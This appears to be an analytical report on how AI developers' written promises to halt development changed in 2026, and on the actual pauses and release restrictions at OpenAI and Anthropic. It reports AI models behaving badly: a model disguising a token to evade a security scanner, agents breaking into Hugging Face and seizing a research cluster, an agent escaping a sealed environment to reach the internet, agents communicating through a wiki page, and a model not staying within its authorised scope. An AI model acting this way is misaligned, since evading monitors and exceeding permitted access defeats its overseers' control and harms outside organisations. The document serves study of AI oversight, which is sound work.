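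Schelling suggests a way to start cooperating without much trust. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, each may be tempted to let the other pay first and then not pay. If they divide the gift into many small payments, neither risks more than one. Two developers could similarly halt for a week at a time, each renewing its halt only after confirming the other's. An honest developer would then lose at most a week, provided it could confirm within that week whether its rival had halted.

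Inspectors would also have to get faster as a joint halt went on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer and a follower six months behind it, both of which keep gaining computing power during the halt. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After both had complied for two years, it would need less than six. These figures are nearly the same whether the period of rapid AI progress would last 18 months or 36 at full speed. An inspection system that took eight months to uncover a secret training run would therefore give the leader enough warning in the first month of the halt, but not at the end of the second year.

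## How written promises to halt have changed under competition

Anthropic has openly weakened its promise to halt, publishing each new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with an account of what changed. In 2023, the company said the policy implicitly required it to pause training whenever its safety work fell behind its models. The July 2026 version commits Anthropic to delay development in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing.

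### From 2023 to version 2.2

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of conditional commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, the company had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because models that dangerous were still several generations away. Anthropic therefore made the most demanding part of the promise without knowing how hard it would be to keep.

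Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but loosened some of the details. Anthropic had just reviewed its compliance and found, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026), that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk but that it needed more flexibility, so it extended the testing interval from three months to six. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, but added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

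Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model's weights. The previous version had made an exception only for the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that criminals were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. These arguments are reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just when it had to start meeting it.

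Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the basic promise. It opens by describing a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

That version was also in force when SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published Stelling and colleagues' study of twelve frameworks in December 2025. No company in the study scored above 50% for a duty to put development on hold. The scores measure the frameworks' wording rather than the companies' conduct, and they show that written promises to halt were already weak before Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind revised theirs.

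### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic could see that the undefined part of its promise would soon apply. On 10 February, it said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, but that ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Although the model had not crossed it, Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk.

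The higher thresholds were the main difficulty. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, explained why in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay on the forum LessWrong. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

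Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February, two weeks after the announcement about Opus 4.6. The company had not yet reached the point where it would have had to halt, but it knew roughly when it might.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the highest requirements. As an example of the last, it cited a report by the research institute RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

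#### The collective-action argument

The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If one developer stops to improve its safeguards while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

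When a developer has careless rivals, halting alone raises the total risk only if those rivals become more dangerous as a result. Suppose five developers each add one percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophe. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from five points to four. If the other four would each add 1.3 points without the cautious developer's research and example, the total rises to 5.2.

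Suppose the cautious developer's newest model proves misaligned and raises the company's contribution from one point to three, bringing the total to seven. Even a complete shutdown of the company would then lower the total, to 5.2. Halting only the misaligned model and continuing safety research with older ones would lower it further. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument is much stronger against a long stop to all frontier work than against halting a particular model found to be dangerous.

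Anthropic did not write a separate promise for the second case. Its own plan for misaligned models in high-stakes settings is to report on their capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee that it will.

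### What Anthropic still promises

When METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, it included an exception, which Karnofsky quotes. A developer could continue building dangerous models if it believed that other developers' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

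METR's clause requires a developer to halt unless it can justify continuing, whereas the new commitments in Appendix A of Anthropic's policy let the company continue unless it is in one of two defined situations. A third commitment requires effort but not necessarily delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
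| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay development and deployment until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

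The first commitment ends when Anthropic loses its lead. The median lead on Epoch's index has been about seven weeks, so if Anthropic had a typical lead and stopped all work, its rivals would soon catch up and the commitment would no longer apply. The company does not say how large a "significant" lead is.

The second commitment depends on the least careful competitor. If four rivals had excellent safeguards and a fifth had poor ones, the commitment would not require Anthropic to match the four. Neither commitment covers the most ordinary kind of race, in which two or three companies are equally advanced and at least one of them takes risks.

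Both also apply only to models that Anthropic calls highly capable, meaning those that have crossed its threshold for automated research. A model can cross it by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double the previous rate and to find it plausible that automated research is largely responsible. In the company's example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means making two years of such progress in one, which is 81-fold growth.

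In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross the threshold merely because progress would be much slower without it. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while other obstacles halved it, the overall rate would stay constant and the tools would not meet this test. That reading makes sense for the company's aim of identifying the start of rapid self-improvement. But the threshold is a poor trigger for a halt over misalignment, because a model could repeatedly deceive the engineers who use it without being able to replace them or double the rate of progress.

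Anthropic remains free to pause where no commitment requires it to. It clarified this in version 3.1, after readers found the wording of version 3.0 unclear, and now says it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases. Outsiders cannot hold the company to that statement.

#### Escape clauses elsewhere

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

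That last condition limits how far OpenAI can loosen its safeguards in response to a rival, but two companies with the same clause could still take turns loosening theirs. Each would stay, or claim to stay, slightly stricter than the other had been, and both would end up with much weaker safeguards than they started with if a third developer kept lowering the standard. The public acknowledgement would at least let others see this happening.

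Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to judge its security by what others provide, so a weaker industry standard can reduce the company's own duties without any announcement.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky argues that people misread the old policy. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if other developers did not. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat every loosening as dishonourable.

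He also denies that a voluntary pause was ever a main goal. He had worked with METR on the original idea and remembers three aims. The policies would push companies to build safeguards by making it embarrassing to fall short, let them try out practices that governments could later require by law, and help people agree on which risks were real. He argues that none of these aims needs an unbreakable promise.

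The second aim explains much of Karnofsky's attitude to a company halting alone. If politicians had been eager to act, voluntary safeguards could have become the legal minimum. Since they were not, he thinks a company that halts alone is unlikely to persuade them, because the evidence is too unclear. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that its model posed little risk of helping people build biological or chemical weapons. Nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky suspects that if Anthropic had halted during those months, most people would have thought it was raising a false alarm.

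He also objects to rigid promises because a company that commits itself to the wrong safeguard may waste its safety staff's time on it, follow the letter of the rule while ignoring its purpose, and turn colleagues against safety work. He would rather get the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". He doesn't rule out that stopping alone to raise the alarm could someday be Anthropic's best option, but he doesn't want the company to commit to that in advance.

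His account of preparing for ASL-4 may be the most useful part of the essay for judging halt promises. He felt that the company's risk assessment had come under "distortive pressures". Any developer feels the same pull towards a reassuring estimate when a finding of danger would make it stop. An extremely burdensome promise can therefore damage the evidence meant to trigger it. Making the promise less burdensome relieves that pressure, but only because much less then depends on the finding.

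### The critics' case

People who objected to the rewrite had wanted the policy because they did not expect to agree with Anthropic's later judgement. They thought the policy had never limited what the company could do, since the company could rewrite it just before it would have to comply. Anthropic's warning that it might revise the policy does not answer this objection, because it shows that the weakness was there from the start.

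Anthropic's rules for changing the policy partly support the critics. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board but has no veto over the policy. The same two executives make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development should go ahead. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the assessment. This requirement is a real check, but everyone involved is part of the company's own governance.

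Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed the rewrite among reasons to doubt what Anthropic has become. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) relays his criticism that the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework to comply with the law, with nothing binding on internal use. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety or principle, including its strict filtering of biological questions and the delay of Mythos. This reply concerns Anthropic's conduct rather than the promises Calvin was criticizing. Mowshowitz accepts that these were sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice.

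GovAI, an AI governance research centre, takes a middle position in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice, and welcomes the new risk reports, though they rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate replacements. Six weeks after Anthropic's rewrite, Meta removed the words "stop development" from its own promise. Meta may have planned this long before, and there is no evidence that Anthropic's change caused it.

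The critics' phrase "never a commitment" is accurate for the expensive part of the old promise but too strong for the rest. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something very much like the policy. Staff in many departments had to build filters into its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and get partner companies to run the same filters. They had to do this work because of the policy, even though the company could have rewritten it at any time.

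Amodei has since made a much shorter promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The passage containing the promise gives no test for reaching that belief. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why the company would notice that it could no longer build AI safely, or why it would then stop. The promise also would not apply if Anthropic found that one model was misaligned but still believed that it would get the next one right.

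In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed training and releases. He called the delays "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Appendix A does not appear to have required them, so the company was doing more than it had promised. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a binding rule, though six weeks is much shorter than the multi-year pause he thought the old policy might require.

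### Did promises about deployment survive better?

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes its existing safeguards against misuse.

| Before the rewrite | In version 3.4 | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Anthropic will maintain or improve them | No |
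| Much stronger protections for more dangerous models, largely undefined | Anthropic will extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses, and recommends the stronger standard to the industry | The stronger standard does |
| No deployment without adequate safeguards | Anthropic will delay in the two situations in Appendix A | Yes |
| No training without adequate safeguards | Anthropic will delay in the same two situations | Yes |

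The first row fits the idea that promises last longer when they cost less to keep. Anthropic says it put its ASL-3 protections in place alone and "at reasonable costs". It has also kept improving them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. The target was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find such weaknesses.

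But in the old policy Anthropic also promised to restrict deployment in the strict sense, by withholding any model that lacked adequate safeguards. It made that promise conditional in the same revision, and on the same terms, as its promise to halt training. If restrictions were more durable by nature, the company could have kept an unconditional promise to withhold dangerous models from customers and given up only the promise to stop building them. It chose not to, perhaps because withholding its best models for years would cost it the revenue that pays for its research.

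The promise that survived best let Anthropic keep selling its models, and the company had already fulfilled it. By February 2026, Anthropic had built the filters and arranged its products around them, so maintaining them cost less than the original work, and removing them would have been embarrassing. The main costs of a halt, by contrast, begin when the company stops and continue until it restarts.

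### Cost, secrecy and what rivals can see

This history supports the premise that cost decides which promises last. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could afford and gave up the unconditional promises that might have stopped it for years, partly because it also doubted that some of the required security was achievable at all. For a halt promise, that doubt is largely a concern about cost too, because a developer that cannot build the safeguards it needs before continuing faces a halt with no end date, which is the most expensive kind.

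The record gives less direct support to the premise about observability. Anthropic weakened its promise openly, publishing the new text and its reasons on the day the text took effect. Its current rules still require it to publish every revision by the day it takes effect and to record what changed. This visibility did not prevent the weakening. As the theory of open revision predicts, a developer that can change its promise publicly has no need to break it in secret. Because Anthropic never reached the point where the old policy clearly required it to stop training, the episode cannot show whether outsiders would have noticed a secret breach.

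In a smaller change, Anthropic loosened its requirement to share risk reports with its own staff. Until July 2026, it had to share the complete version of each report with all employees who had regular clearance. It now has to share that version with at least 200, while the others receive one with minimal cuts. The company said some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely as it grew. The change also leaves fewer people able to compare the full report with the public one and object.

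Observability matters most when Anthropic assesses its competitors, because neither of its commitments to delay applies without clear or strong evidence about models they have not released and safeguards they may not describe. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in one of the situations it has defined. If a rival had excellent safeguards but could not prove it, Anthropic could honestly conclude that the condition was not met and carry on. The rival would see only that Anthropic had carried on, and would have one more reason not to stop.

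## The halts and release restrictions of 2026 compared

In the first months of 2026, Anthropic and Meta weakened their written promises to halt. Over the rest of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their work at least eight times, and both withheld models or functions from customers. Almost every date below comes from the developer concerned.

| Halt | Trigger | Scope | Start | End | When outsiders learned | Who confirmed it |
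|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | The model got around its restrictions | Internal use of one model | Not given | Several weeks before 20 July, for limited access | 20 July | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's RL pause | Attack on Hugging Face | RL training of its latest models intended for deployment | On or after 20 July | Two weeks later | 18 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Internal Model 1 | The model drove most of the attack | The model's weights | Not given | Not given | 26 August | OpenAI |
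| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | The attack and Astra's cyber capability | One run | Not given | 28 August | Start: 18 August; end: 1 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's work on Astra | Possible Critical cyber capability | Internal activities below a new security standard | 7 August | Gradual, with many still paused on 18 August | 7 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's summer halts | Apparently, break-ins by its models during tests | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Not given | After several weeks | 31 August | Anthropic |
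| OpenAI's September pause | An agent reached the internet from a sealed environment | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September for one run, by 25 September for the rest | 1 October | Start: 25 September; end: 23 October | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Time for safety and security work | Pretraining of its next model | By November | January 2027 at the earliest | November | Anthropic |

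| Restriction | Trigger | Scope | Start | End | When outsiders learned | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber capability | Selected partners only | 7 April | No general release, but a public successor in June | 7 April | Anthropic, and anyone who tried to buy it |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unclear | Suspension after public launch | June | Unclear | June | Unclear |
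| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber capability | Delayed release, then limits on advanced cyber functions | 7 August | Release on 3 September, with the limits in place | 7 August (delay), 1 September (limits) | OpenAI, a White House official (delay), and anyone who tests the limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Planned October release | By 28 September | Not given | 28 September | A newspaper report |

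### A suspended model inside OpenAI

A halt is most needed when a model acts against its developer's wishes, and the earliest of these halts came close to that case. OpenAI had given some staff monitored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they met a barrier, but this one kept looking for a way past. In one task, it tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions until a scanner detected the authentication token (a digital key) it was using. According to OpenAI, the model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. It stated in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

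OpenAI suspended internal use of the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The misses included a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on a machine if it had not timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access for staff.

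OpenAI called this halt because of what it saw the model doing, and cited no clause of its safety framework as the reason. Stopping probably caused little disruption, since few people were using the model.

### The pause of July and August

On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. The agents had also taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

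The two-week pause in RL training also fell in this period, but OpenAI gave no start or end date. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August and described it in the past tense, so the public learned of it after it had ended.

The pause covered RL training of the latest models "intended for deployment". Taken literally, this excluded the model that had caused most of the trouble, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI separately quarantined its weights, which it mentioned in half a sentence. In form, this quarantine was the strictest halt of the year.

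#### A second trigger

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. The quote is one of the few outside confirmations of any response that year, but it confirms only that OpenAI had described its plans.

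Fortune reported that OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. If so, August was the closest any developer came in 2026 to having to keep a written promise to halt. The halt was only partial, because OpenAI named its new security controls in the same announcement and Astra training that met them could continue. This fits the promise, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. However, OpenAI did act before it was certain, since it did not formally designate Astra as Critical until 1 September.

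#### What continued

Much of OpenAI's research continued throughout. The company used smaller training runs and evaluations to study its models' behaviour and check its safeguards, and it moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. Most of the computing power taken from Astra went to other models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety, and OpenAI later confirmed that it had redirected staff to security, safety and alignment.

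The restrictions on Astra lasted longer than the two-week pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related workloads were still paused. On 26 August, OpenAI said some research was "slowly resuming". According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. Even if that hold began on 20 July, it lasted less than six weeks. OpenAI released Astra six days after the hold ended.

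#### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI's explanations of the pause do not quite agree. On 18 August, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* relays an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that no single incident had prompted the decision. He said the company's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while advancing faster than expected. But on 6 September, OpenAI described the pause as a step it took after the Hugging Face incident to carry out its commitment to slow or stop work it could not adequately safeguard.

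These accounts can all be partly true, because the incident may have prompted OpenAI to act on a wider worry. The difference still matters for predicting what OpenAI will do next. A company that stops because it sees a general tendency towards misalignment might stop again before anything goes wrong, while one that stops because its agents have broken into someone else's servers might wait until that happens again.

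### The September pause and the unreported restart

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It had been given only a stored copy of the web to search, and its searches failed. It then found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the live internet, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. In its safety case, the structured argument that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

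Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which led to confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not dismiss one of the most serious alerts within 30 minutes. To keep a promise to halt, a developer also needs a reliable way to stop a run and staff who know when to use it.

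#### From one run to all frontier work

OpenAI first stopped only the affected run and later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. This wording is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, OpenAI could have continued training that involved no tools, such as pretraining. If it applies only to inference, all training of those models had to stop. Most of the press took the second reading. The restart announcement fits the first reading a little better, because OpenAI said it had resumed RL training and internal inference and did not mention pretraining.

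News reports also disagreed about the cause. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dated the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to the escape of 20 September. The incident report is better evidence of what prompted the decision, but the disclosure about federal websites may have influenced when OpenAI announced the pause.

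The Los Angeles Times called this the second time in three months that OpenAI had halted development. In August, Fortune had called the summer pause OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns. Neither count includes the earlier suspension of the long-horizon model, perhaps because the reporters did not regard internal use as development.

#### What OpenAI did during the pause

Before restarting, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test its systems further by attacking them. These conditions are more precise than a promise to wait until things feel safe, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had met them.

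The testers were teams of AI agents trying to break out, so some agents were using tools while OpenAI had paused tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI may have made an exception or used weaker models. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and faulty settings in OpenAI's own services, which they used to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

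These results are good evidence that the pause was worthwhile, because OpenAI found several ways out besides the one that had prompted the pause. If it had fixed only that one and carried on, the next agent might have found another.

#### When the pause ended

OpenAI stopped a single run on 20 September, began a wider pause after that, by 25 September at the latest, and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune reports a pause of 11 days, which counts from the first stop. The wider pause lasted between 6 and 11 days.

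OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, and no news outlet appears to have reported it earlier. For 22 days, at least twice as long as the pause itself, anyone relying on public information would have thought that OpenAI's frontier training was still on hold. When OpenAI announced the pause, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but it did not promise to announce the restart when it happened.

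On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. According to the Straits Times, OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

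### Anthropic's halts

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. If those weeks were over by 31 August, at least part of the halt was probably under way when Anthropic made its earlier statement.

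The two statements may be compatible. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations, and it may have blamed the tests more than the models. Even so, a reporter who relied on Anthropic's August statement would have concluded that OpenAI was halting some of its work and Anthropic was not.

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, announced in November, was different because no single incident forced it. The company also announced in advance the earliest date the delay could end, which OpenAI did not do for any of its halts.

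### The release restrictions

Outsiders could follow the restriction on Astra much more closely than any of the halts. They learned of the delay on 7 August, the limits on cyber functions on 1 September and the release on 3 September. Anyone with an account could then send the model a forbidden request and see whether it refused.

OpenAI delayed Astra only briefly, releasing it less than four weeks after saying that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It withheld only the most advanced cyber functions, so it gave up little of what made the model valuable. Axios reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra a "generational leap" at the launch.

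These limits addressed what customers might do with Astra, but OpenAI relied on better behaviour to limit what the model might do by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. British government testers later found that a pre-release version of Astra, with its cyber filters switched off, carried out a simulated attack on forbidden targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). The tests differed, so both results may be correct, but a clean score on one test is weak evidence that a model will stay within its limits on another.

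#### A misaligned model withheld from customers

The restriction on GPT-6.1 Astra is the most revealing. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, which is a sign of misalignment. But OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, on which later training builds, and planned to train it further.

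Cancelling the launch protected customers and anyone their agents might have harmed, but it did not reduce the danger inside the company, where the next round of training would take place. Further training may be the best way to correct the fault, and it need not be reckless if the environment is secure. But eight days before the newspaper's report, another model had escaped from an environment that OpenAI had thought was sealed.

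This case also shows that a restriction can be hard to detect. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, or whether the model had been shelved or was merely late. Customers notice when a developer withdraws something they already use, but they learn about a dropped, unannounced release, like a halt, only if the company discloses it or someone leaks it.

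The suspension of Claude Fable 5 soon after its June launch would be evidence of voluntary restraint only if Anthropic chose to suspend the model in order to limit a danger. Without a reliable account of who ordered the suspension and why, it is not evidence for or against the company.

### Length and cost

These cases show that developers will sometimes halt valuable work. OpenAI delayed its largest planned RL run and said that the summer's measures had come at great cost. After the September escape, it also abandoned one model, saying it would not resume training "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". A pause only delays the benefits of a training run, but by abandoning the model OpenAI lost whatever it had spent on the run and whatever the finished model might have earned.

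Every halt with known dates was short. OpenAI's dated halts were all shorter than the typical lead over a rival of about seven weeks, though Anthropic's six-week delay came close. Developers have therefore shown that they will give up part of a typical lead, but not that they will accept falling behind.

The halts were also partial. OpenAI's two-week pause applied to one stage of training for one group of models, and Axios wrote in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

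Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview may have been the longest response of 2026. Anthropic withheld the model from general customers in April and offered them a successor, Fable 5, about two months later. A restriction can last longer than a halt partly because the developer keeps using the model. The difference was small in August, though. OpenAI restarted its largest planned RL run 21 days after announcing its finding about Astra on 7 August, and released Astra 27 days after the announcement.

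### Why the evidence is limited

#### The triggers were unusually clear

Most of these halts followed a security incident or a finding about cyber capability. OpenAI described several of the incidents as misalignment, but neither company said it was applying a written rule to halt when a model proves misaligned. Only Astra's case involved a framework threshold, and that threshold concerned cyberattacks.

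Managers also could not dispute that the events had happened, though they could argue about the causes. OpenAI had logs of its agents breaking into servers and a record of the questions one agent had sent to a chatbot. A halt would be harder to agree on if a model had only behaved suspiciously in a test and colleagues disagreed about what the logs meant. None of the disclosed cases shows what a developer would do in that situation.

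#### Missing cases

Outsiders know about the halts that developers chose to disclose. They know much less about halts that stayed secret, and even less about proposed halts that managers rejected.

OpenAI's account of the summer describes one occasion when it went on with its cyber evaluations after a security incident. The company opened the incident on 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal software service. It rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations, and on 11 July the agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the people leading the July response did not realise how significant this was. The public learned of the missed warning on 26 August, after a much larger incident had led to a full investigation.

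Other incidents came out late. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reported that OpenAI delayed disclosing a similar case while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. In that case, a model used a wiki page as a message board for agents.

Selective disclosure can make a developer appear to halt much more often than it does. Suppose a developer faces ten alarms in a year, halts after five and continues after the other five. If it discloses four of the halts but only one of the times it continued, outsiders would see an 80% halt rate when the true rate is 50%.

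#### Other reasons to stop

Some of these halts would have made sense to a company with no interest in AI safety. When intruders take administrator control of a research cluster, any competent business shuts down the affected services and repairs them. The July shutdown was partly ordinary incident response, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would halt a misaligned model that had done no damage.

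Public pressure may also have played a part. Lawmakers were urging the companies to slow down, and by August the leading developers were using the word "pacing" and had signed a joint letter about it. A company that supports pacing gains some goodwill when it halts its own work.

Scarce computing power could have made some halts easier to accept, because Anthropic may be able to use the chips freed by a delay to serve waiting customers. There is no evidence that this was why it delayed pretraining, and Amodei called the delays costly. But outsiders cannot tell whether it was a motive without knowing how Anthropic used the chips during the delay.

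OpenAI's abandonment of the September model is harder to explain in these ways, because the company could have fixed the network and continued the run. How much this decision proves depends on how valuable the model was. The Straits Times describes it only as a research model, so OpenAI may have lost a major project or an experiment it could easily repeat.

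## Ways to make a halt checkable and costly to break

A self-interested developer keeps a promise to halt if C ≤ H + min(p × L, R), a condition most halts don't meet. Here C is the cost of halting, H the harm to the developer that halting avoids, p the chance that outsiders detect a secret breach, L the developer's loss if they do, and R the cost of rewriting the promise openly.

Five kinds of measure could change that, each by a different route.

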